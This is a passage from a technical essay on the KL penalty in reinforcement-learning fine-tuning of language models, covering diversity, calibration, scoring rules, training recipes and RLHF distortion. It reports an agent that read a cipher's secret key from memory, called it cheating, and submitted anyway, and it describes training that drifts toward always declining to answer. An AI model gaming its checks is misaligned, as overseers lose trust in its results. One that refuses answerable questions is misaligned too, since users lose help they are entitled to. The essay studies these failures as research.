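Other losses of diversity harm even a user who wants a single answer. The clearest case is the sudden drops in accuracy that Huang and colleagues observed. When they prompted their models to use particular methods, distinct ways of reasoning had become harder to elicit, so the models hadn't just stopped using methods they didn't need. Their remedy was to suggest several methods for each training problem and keep any one from dominating. This raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong alternatives.

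Sameness can also be harmful when each user is satisfied. If a million students ask for help with an essay and all get the same good argument, each student may be content, but their teachers and readers have reason to complain. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes this pattern, and d'Aliberti and colleagues cite later work on a similar loss of variety in public argument. A reward that scores each answer separately can't reflect this harm, and the KL penalty limits it only to the extent that the base model's answers are varied.

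Most of these experiments sampled each answer separately, which may overstate the loss of diversity for someone who can ask for alternatives. A model that always colours a graph the same way might still produce five colourings when a user requests five. *Verbalized Sampling* relies on this by asking for several answers together with their probabilities. d'Aliberti and colleagues found two other simple remedies. Combining answers from two different models covers more solutions than using either alone, because each model tends to repeat different solutions. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, can also reveal more solutions, though it sometimes lowers accuracy.

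## Effects on calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right, and a language model has two kinds of probability to check. If a model gives the same answer every time, asking it again doesn't reveal its uncertainty.

We can measure a model's calibration using either the probability with which it samples an answer or the confidence it states, as when it writes "I'm 70% sure". Suppose we ask a model many questions 50 times each, and pick out those where its most common answer comes up 70% of the time. Its sampling is calibrated if that answer is right for 70% of them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidences were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities it gave to its answers.

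### Why prediction favours calibrated sampling

Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Consider a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where A is the right answer to 70% of them and B to the other 30%. If the training text is accurate and the model gives A probability p throughout the group, its average loss is

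−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The derivative is zero at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. At p = 0.99 the average loss is 1.39, because the loss is large whenever the answer is B.

Pretraining doesn't reach the lowest possible loss, but calibration doesn't require it to. Suppose we multiply the probability of the model's most probable answer by exp(τ), then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. If that answer has probability p and is right a fraction a of the time, a small τ changes the loss at the rate p − a. An overconfident model could therefore lower its loss by giving its top answers less probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, with τ depending on the model's confidence, would lower its loss. They argue that pretraining is unlikely to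 miss such an easy improvement. To make the adjustment, though, the model must predict which answer it will give before it starts writing, which is harder for a problem that needs a long calculation than for a question like the capital of France.

The KL-regularized optimum also multiplies base probabilities by the exponential of the scaled reward. If the base model is calibrated, pretraining has already reached the point where further reweighting of this kind makes its predictions worse.

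### What a reward for correctness does

Now reward the model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over the same group of questions, always answering A earns 0.7 on average and always answering B earns 0.3. The model can't tell the questions apart, so it has to use one probability p for all of them, and the objective is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) − β KL(π, π0)

The base odds of A against B are 0.7/0.3, and the difference in average reward is 0.4, so at the optimum

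p/(1 − p) = (0.7/0.3) exp(0.4/β)

| β | Probability of A | Sampled answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| base model | 70% | 58% |
| 10 | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 83.9% | 63.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 69.7% |

At β = 0.1 the model gives A almost every time, although A is right for only 70% of the questions. Keeping the sampling calibrated, with p within one percentage point of 70%, requires a β of about 8.3 or more, and training then raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

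The model is overconfident because it cannot tell the questions apart. If it could, β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of each correct answer by 22,000, and the model would be nearly certain and nearly always right. Training may bring it close to that on the training questions, but not on new questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

This complicates the argument of Korbak and colleagues, who defended a full distribution partly because it lets people measure a model's uncertainty. The optimum keeps a full distribution, but with the probabilities pushed toward certainty.

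Someone who can read the probabilities directly can undo much of the overconfidence by raising the temperature, which divides the log-odds by a constant. In the example with β = 0.1, a temperature of 6 lowers 99.2% to 69%. At the same temperature, an answer that should have 90% ends up at about 85%, so a single temperature corrects most of the error but not all of it.

### Before and after post-training

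Early measurements are consistent with this. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) reports that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that calibration improved with size. The RLHF models in the study looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretrained GPT-4 as highly calibrated on a set of exam questions, and much less so after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining).

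Nakkiran and colleagues extended this to open-ended answers, in over 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Nearly all base models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated, including very small ones. In one family of Mistral models, supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same prediction loss as pretraining, mostly preserved calibration. Direct preference optimization, which targets the KL-regularized optimum, then made the model significantly miscalibrated.

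Staying near the base model wouldn't always help calibration, however. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. On school maths, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions, taking confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, this error rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after tuning. Across the five pairs, wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. Chat formatting explains part of the rise, but when three tuned models received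 the same kind of bare prompt as their base models, they still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models did. The Llama model's accuracy also fell by about ten points.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on correctness raised its average confidence on competition maths from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence was high even when its answers were wrong. Part of the problem is that researchers measure confidence at the token that states the decision, after the model has finished reasoning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that a base model's probability for that token was nearly always close to 1, whether the decision was right or wrong. A reward for correctness can't favour well-calibrated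 attempts if there are almost none.

### What recent models state

Companies rarely release the sampling probabilities of their strongest models, so recent tests mostly use the confidence that models state. The results vary a lot between models. On questions about real events from the prediction market Kalshi, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) measured a calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, although their accuracies were only four points apart. On average, the models tested were wrong 27% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

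Newer models still differ in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that better calibration generally accompanied larger model size and more reasoning, but one of Google's newest small models was the worst calibrated of those tested.

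Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities were far too high, but it tended to give higher ones to the problems it went on to solve. Confidences can therefore be badly calibrated and still carry information. *BAS* (2026) used this information by fitting a correction to stated confidences on a sample of questions with known answers, which typically cut calibration error on a hard factual test from 60–90% to a few percent.

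Like the repeated graph colourings, these results can't show how much the KL-regularized objective contributes to the overconfidence. But overconfidence varies enough between models that it is probably not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning.

### Paying for guesses

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a guess always has some chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading.

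They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance c of being right then expects

c − (1 − c) t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c exceeds t. With a threshold of 0.5, answering A in the 70/30 example earns 0.4 on average. With a threshold of 0.9, it loses 2 points, and the model should say that it doesn't know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) put a similar idea into training, and found that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

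### Paying for honesty

A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating the true probability gets the best expected score. The Brier score is a common example. If a model states confidence q, it loses (1 − q)² when it is right and q² when it is wrong. With a chance c of being right, its expected loss is

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

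The model can't change the last term by changing q, so it does best with q = c.

Using this score alone would be a mistake, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of zero and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the Brier loss from the usual reward for correctness. The expected total simplifies to

c² − (q − c)²

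An honest model's expected reward is c², so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the 70/30 example, answering A with 70% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.49. Answering A with 99% confidence gives 0.41, and sampling A and B in proportion to their probabilities, with an honest confidence each time, gives 0.37.

Some proper scoring rules don't work here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence.

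Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining information from several passages. They removed some relevant passages so that the answer would often be uncertain.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
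| Trained on correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness lowered calibration error on HotpotQA because it raised accuracy. The trained model's stated confidences were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that always claims to be certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is exactly 0.37 if it is right 63% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that differences in accuracy confound comparisons of this kind. The Brier reward's result is much harder to explain by accuracy, since the two trained models were about equally accurate.

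Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty, but their error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The choice of training algorithm can also undo the benefit of a good reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to predict the results of gene experiments, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with three other versions of reinforcement learning. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples, and removing that step fixed the miscalibration. When the unlikely outcome occurs, overconfident predictions score very badly and make the spread large, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

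A model's stated confidences can also bunch around a few values after training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduced this bunching by first fine-tuning the model on examples with suitable confidences.

### Calibrated sampling or an honest best answer

If the reward were perfect, a user who asks a question once would get a correct answer more often from the model's best answer than from a random sample, as the earlier comparison showed. An honest statement of confidence also shows the user that the answer may be wrong, which a single sample does not. In the 70/30 example, the user would need about 80 samples to estimate the model's 70% preference for A to within ten percentage points from sampling alone.

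Calibrated sampling can also look quite bad when the model knows little. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a calibrated base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It states the dates it invents in the same tone as the ones it knows. "I don't know" would be a better answer, but a model that always said so when unsure would no longer match the distribution of its training text.

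Sampling probabilities are useful for checking a model, even if nobody wants them in its answers. A model may have learned to write "95%" because people like to read it, whereas measuring how much its repeated answers disagree doesn't rely on its stated confidence. But this check works only if the samples still reflect the model's uncertainty. Huang and colleagues tested a version that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one 78% of the time with base models, but only 51% of the time with instruction-tuned models, about the same as guessing. The optimum at β = 0.1 would have the same weakness, since ten draws in the 70/30 example would all be A about 92% of the time.

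A developer who wants the check can keep the base model for it and still train the deployed model to give its best answer. *BaseCal* (2026) already uses signals from a base model to correct the overconfidence of its post-trained version.

A scoring rule requires somebody to know the right answer. If raters accept a popular mistake, the model learns to state the probability that raters will accept its answer rather than the probability that the answer is true. A calibrated base model is therefore valuable as a second estimate when the reward is imperfect.

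A KL penalty on the deployed model can interfere with honest statements. Suppose the right confidence is 70%, but the base model writes "95%" nine times as often as "70%", and the reward includes the Brier score. With β = 0.02, a model choosing between the two would still claim 95% confidence 28% of the time.

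## Effects on helpfulness and problem solving

Since 2025, many developers have dropped the KL penalty when a program checks the model's answers, but developers have mostly kept it when training on learned reward models. This pattern is expected if the penalty is a hedge against flaws in the reward, because a program that checks a maths answer usually leaves less to exploit than a reward model does. But the pattern could have other causes, since the two kinds of training differ in other ways and developers now have other methods for keeping training stable.

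### Who has dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) is a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for maths problems with whole-number answers, which earn 1 if right and −1 if wrong. It drops the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. That explains why the penalty would get in the way, but not why removing it would be safe. *DAPO* also avoids reward models because training tends to exploit them, which fits better with the reading of the KL term as a hedge against flawed rewards. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long answers, follows *DAPO* in removing the term.

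Larger projects have also trained without a KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model, says its developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". That training uses pass-or-fail rewards, some of which are decided by judge models. Lambert reports that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In its developers' tests, *Kimi K3* (2026) trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so a model can evidently become a strong general assistant without the penalty.

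For RLHF, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives typical coefficients of 0.001 to 0.05. Direct preference optimization can't do without β at all, since, as Lambert explains, its loss sets the distance penalty explicitly. For each pair of answers the loss is

−ln σ(β × [ln(π/π0) for the chosen answer − ln(π/π0) for the rejected one])

With β = 0, this loss equals ln 2 whatever the model does, so the model learns nothing. Laboratories report less about online training with reward models. *GLM-5* describes a later stage that uses them and doesn't mention a KL term there.

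### Limits on each update

Most of these recipes limit how much the model changes at each step. Training alternates between generating a batch of answers and adjusting the model on them, often several times per batch. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and let A be how much better the answer scored than the average for that prompt. Clipped training maximizes

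min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

If A is positive and ρ is already above 1 + ε, raising the token's probability further doesn't increase this expression, so the batch no longer pushes that probability up.

The usual ε is 0.2, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 per batch. A token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* found that the limit held back unusual tokens, so it raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. Accuracy on a maths competition rose from 36% to 38% with this change, and from 30% to 50% with all the changes the paper lists. The list doesn't include removing the KL term, so we can't tell what that contributed.

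Clipping limits how much the model can change in each batch, but not how much it can change over a whole training run. If a token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2 per batch, it can rise from one in a million to one half in 72 batches. Clipping can therefore replace the KL penalty as an aid to training, but not as a hedge.

When developers train agents that use tools, they generate answers with one copy of the model and train another. The two copies may run on different software, or their weights may diverge during long tasks. Lambert argues that this mismatch now destabilizes training more than distance from the original model does. The remedy is to exclude from training the tokens on which the two copies differ.

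| Recipe | KL penalty | Clipping range for ρ | Tokens left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DAPO* | none | 0.8 to 1.28 | none for mismatch |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | none | 0.8 to 1.28 | the copies' probabilities differ by more than a factor of 2 |

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for command-line agents, also sets β to zero. It leaves out tokens based on the absolute difference in probability between the two copies, with a threshold of 0.1. A token with a probability of 0.001 in one copy and 0.003 in the other would fail the factor-of-2 test but pass this one.

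KL divergence can also serve as a limit on each step. Huang and colleagues, in their analysis of base resets, describe a Kimi-style loss that averages the square of

(1/η) ln[π(y)/π_t(y)] − r(y) + b

over answers from the current model π_t, where b is a baseline and η sets the step size. When the loss is zero, π is proportional to π_t(y) exp(η r(y)), which is the KL-regularized optimum with the current model as base and β = 1/η. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) points out that with pass/fail rewards, repeating exact steps of this kind drives the success rate to one, just as repeated resets of the base do. Developers who use KL divergence this way want a controlled path to the highest reward and have no attachment to the starting point.

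### Hedge or training aid?

Clipping alone can't explain why developers treat the two kinds of reward differently. GRPO originally combined clipped updates with a KL penalty, and so did much RLHF. If clipping made the penalty unnecessary, it should have done so for learned rewards too. This favours the view that the penalty is a hedge, though reasoning models also produce much longer answers, and developers have more reason to let them move away from their base models.

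In experiments, the KL penalty helped stabilize training, at least when other limits were missing. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), two runs without clipping or the ratio ρ collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps, and a strong enough KL penalty could prevent this. In another set-up, a weak penalty (β = 0.001) wasn't enough, and the reward crashed to zero around step 900. The researchers think the penalty restrains the average change while a few unusually sensitive updates cause the crash, but they tested only that one coefficient.

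The penalty may be needed only at the start of training. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a small model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of the model's answers fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. With a penalty weight of β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, accuracy kept improving for much longer. The penalty served almost purely as a training aid here, since the final objective doesn't include it.

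According to Lambert, who worked on the project with Ivison and colleagues, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team dropped it. They instead stabilized training with larger groups of answers, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer and more reliable test computers. With better test computers alone, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000.

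Their work also shows that a reward computed by a program can be far from perfect. A judge model rated the checks for 76.4% of their original tasks as too weak to enforce a correct solution. They repaired the checks instead of adding a penalty, and the trained model's score on a hard benchmark rose from 27.3% to 29.6%. The model still cheated occasionally. When asked to break a cipher, it read the secret key from the program's memory, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway, scoring zero. If the penalty is a hedge, repairing the reward is the better remedy where possible, but the repairs have to continue as the model finds new ways to cheat.

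At the usual coefficients, the KL penalty may not keep a model helpful. Suppose wrong answers lose points, a base model's average reward is −0.3, and it declines to answer 5% of the time. A model that always declines earns 0 and has a divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so it scores higher than the base model on the regularized objective whenever the coefficient β is below 0.1. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* finds that this threshold is above typical RLHF coefficients in realistic cases. Always declining isn't the optimum if the model can recognize some questions it would get right, but training can still get stuck there because a model that never answers gets no signal about answering.

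None of these developers defends staying close to the base model for its own sake, but they chose their settings largely by benchmark scores, which don't reward variety or a natural style. *GLM-5* comes closest to treating human-like writing as a goal. Its developers added answers written by human experts because optimizing on model-generated text tended to produce verbose, formulaic writing. However, the human style came from these new examples, not from a penalty for moving away from the original model.

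### Errors in the penalty itself

Some of the penalty's mixed record may come from faulty implementations, since most of the versions that Shah and colleagues compared have the wrong gradient. If w is a token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model, their two estimates of the KL term are

K1 = −ln w

K3 = w − 1 − ln w

Both KL estimates have the right average, because w − 1 averages to zero over the trained model's own tokens. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies less. But training requires the gradient of the average, and differentiating each estimate gives the wrong gradient, because it ignores how changing the model changes which tokens it samples.

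GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. The K3 term's gradient is then −w times the gradient of ln π, averaged over the model's own tokens. The model's probabilities cancel and leave the base model's, so at each position this is the gradient of forward KL. If an answer is a single token, the target is therefore the forward-KL optimum from the discussion of diversity. In the three-answer example with β = 1, that optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, while the KL-regularized optimum gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so this implementation detail changes the most common answer from B to C.

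Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. Training with K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, was stable and produced better results on maths and on science questions outside the training data. Training with K3 in the loss was also stable. K1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of β, and K3 in the reward made it collapse. A developer who compares one of the faulty versions with training without a penalty could easily conclude that staying close to the reference model is worthless.

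Some software also clips the log-ratio to keep extreme values from disturbing training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that clipping changes the objective, and that more data doesn't remove the resulting error. If the limit is 5, an answer that has become 22,000 times more likely counts as 5 nats instead of 10, and any further increase in its probability adds no penalty. The penalty is then weakest for rare acts, where a hedge is most needed.

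### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. One test compares pass@k, the measure from the diversity benchmark, at small and large k. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that RLVR-trained models did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

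A two-problem example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 1% of the time and the second 0.5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 0.75%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first and averages 50%.

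With pass/fail rewards, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of success on every problem by exp(1/β), so its pass@k is at least as high as the base model's for every k. If a trained model's pass@k falls below its base model's, the cause is the training process or the limits of the network, as with the losses of diversity. Such a shortfall is therefore not a reason to reject the optimum. It also isn't a reason to treat closeness to the base model as a goal, since the optimum's advantage grows as β shrinks.

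The optimum has no sharp line between new and old abilities. A proof that the base model would write once in a billion attempts can become the optimal model's usual answer if β is small enough. Training does impose a limit, because it can't reinforce a success that it never samples. Ivison and colleagues had their model attempt each task 32 times per batch. Every attempt failed on roughly 40% of the tasks, so the model learned nothing from those tasks at that point in training. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time would produce at least one success in only 28% of groups of 32 attempts.

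The trained model did improve on tasks outside its training. Its accuracy on competition maths rose from 72% to 93% when it could use the command line, and it had learned to use the tools on geometry problems, which the original model hadn't. The accuracy figures are averages over single attempts, so they don't settle whether the original would have done as well given a few hundred tries. The answer hardly matters to someone who asks once, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who can check a thousand proofs automatically and needs only one to be right.

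### Forgetting other skills

A model that improves at a new task may get worse at others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), as summarized by Lambert, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills. The divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting with an R² of 0.96. A developer could therefore predict damage to other skills without testing them.

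The advantage came entirely from training on the model's own answers. Pushing down the probability of wrong answers had no discernible effect. Many different models can solve a new task, and training a model on its own successful answers tends to find a solution close to its existing behaviour. This provides some of the benefit of a KL penalty, which helps explain why developers could drop the penalty without ruining their models.

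In another experiment that Lambert describes, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate from images using directions like "north" and "east", then tested it with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy with the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

*RL's Razor* provides good evidence that models that stay closer to the original model keep more of their skills, but it supports the usual penalty only indirectly. The paper measures forward KL, whereas the usual penalty is reverse KL, which penalizes a model much less for no longer giving some of the original model's answers. A strong correlation also doesn't establish that adding a penalty would prevent the forgetting.

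*GLM-5* takes a different approach, which is to let skills decline and then restore them. After separate stages of training on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, the model generates answers to prompts from earlier stages. For each token it receives

ln(teacher's probability / model's probability)

where the teacher is the saved model from the stage that the prompt came from. The average of this quantity is minus the KL divergence from the teacher, so the final stage amounts to a KL penalty with no other reward. The developers use closeness to preserve skills that training has already improved, and they choose a different base for each skill. That is the training-aid reading again. Someone who valued the original distribution for itself would have no reason to prefer these teachers to it.

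### Whose helpfulness?

The measures of helpfulness discussed so far are whether an answer passes a check or scores well on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. A reward model fitted to both users' choices doesn't match either user's preferences.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this can lower average satisfaction. They assume that each user assigns each answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry model, preferring the first with probability σ(s × difference in utility), where s measures how consistently people choose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility it does achieve. With a distortion of 5, average utility might be only a fifth of what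 was possible.

Some loss is unavoidable, because comparisons don't fully reveal how much people care. Let s = 10, and suppose 4.8% of users value one answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value that answer at 0 and every alternative at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, yet the first answer is worth five times as much on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

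(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is 1.08 for s = 1 and 5.0 for s = 10. RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most the square of this. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in s.

The proof uses three answers, which we can picture as a full explanation, a short summary and a poem. Again let s = 10.

| Answer | Utility to 4,999 users in 5,000 | Utility to the other user | Average utility | Wins against the explanation |
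| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |
| Summary | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.2 in 10,000 |
| Poem | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 2.5 in 10,000 |

The summary is worth 500 times as much as the poem on average, but the poem beats the explanation slightly more often than the summary does. A reward model trained almost entirely on comparisons with the explanation therefore scores the poem about 0.09 higher than the summary. Suppose the base model writes summaries and poems equally often and almost never writes a full explanation. A strict enough KL limit keeps explanations rare, so nearly all responses are summaries or poems. With β = 0.02, the small difference in reward makes poems about 110 times as common as summaries.

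Staying close to the base model causes the harm here, since a model that was free to move away from it would give the explanation. Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a model that no other model within the same KL limit beats in direct comparisons. Users would choose a summary over a poem 73% of the time, so this method would produce a model that writes summaries. The method achieves the lowest possible distortion for any base model and any KL limit.

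Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss arises when people compare answers drawn from a very different distribution than the base model's, and so isn't a basic property of RLHF. (Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) For RLHF with clipped rewards, they show that in a representative case the distortion is roughly proportional to s times B, where B limits the log-ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, RLHF has the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. In the example, a developer who asked people to compare the base model's answers would mostly show them summaries and poems, and the reward model would rank the summary first.

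The reply seems right about the cause, and it gives developers the practical rule of collecting comparisons on answers from the base model. Following this rule doesn't remove the loss that occurs because comparisons contain too little information about how much people care. A developer who resets the base model without collecting new comparisons may also bring the mismatch back.

A model with a high average score can still serve a minority badly, because the optimum can exaggerate the majority's preference even when the reward model is exact. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 70–30 split among people that becomes 90–10 in the model. If the base model is evenly split, this happens at a KL coefficient of β = 0.39. Developers use far smaller coefficients, which exaggerate the majority's preference more.
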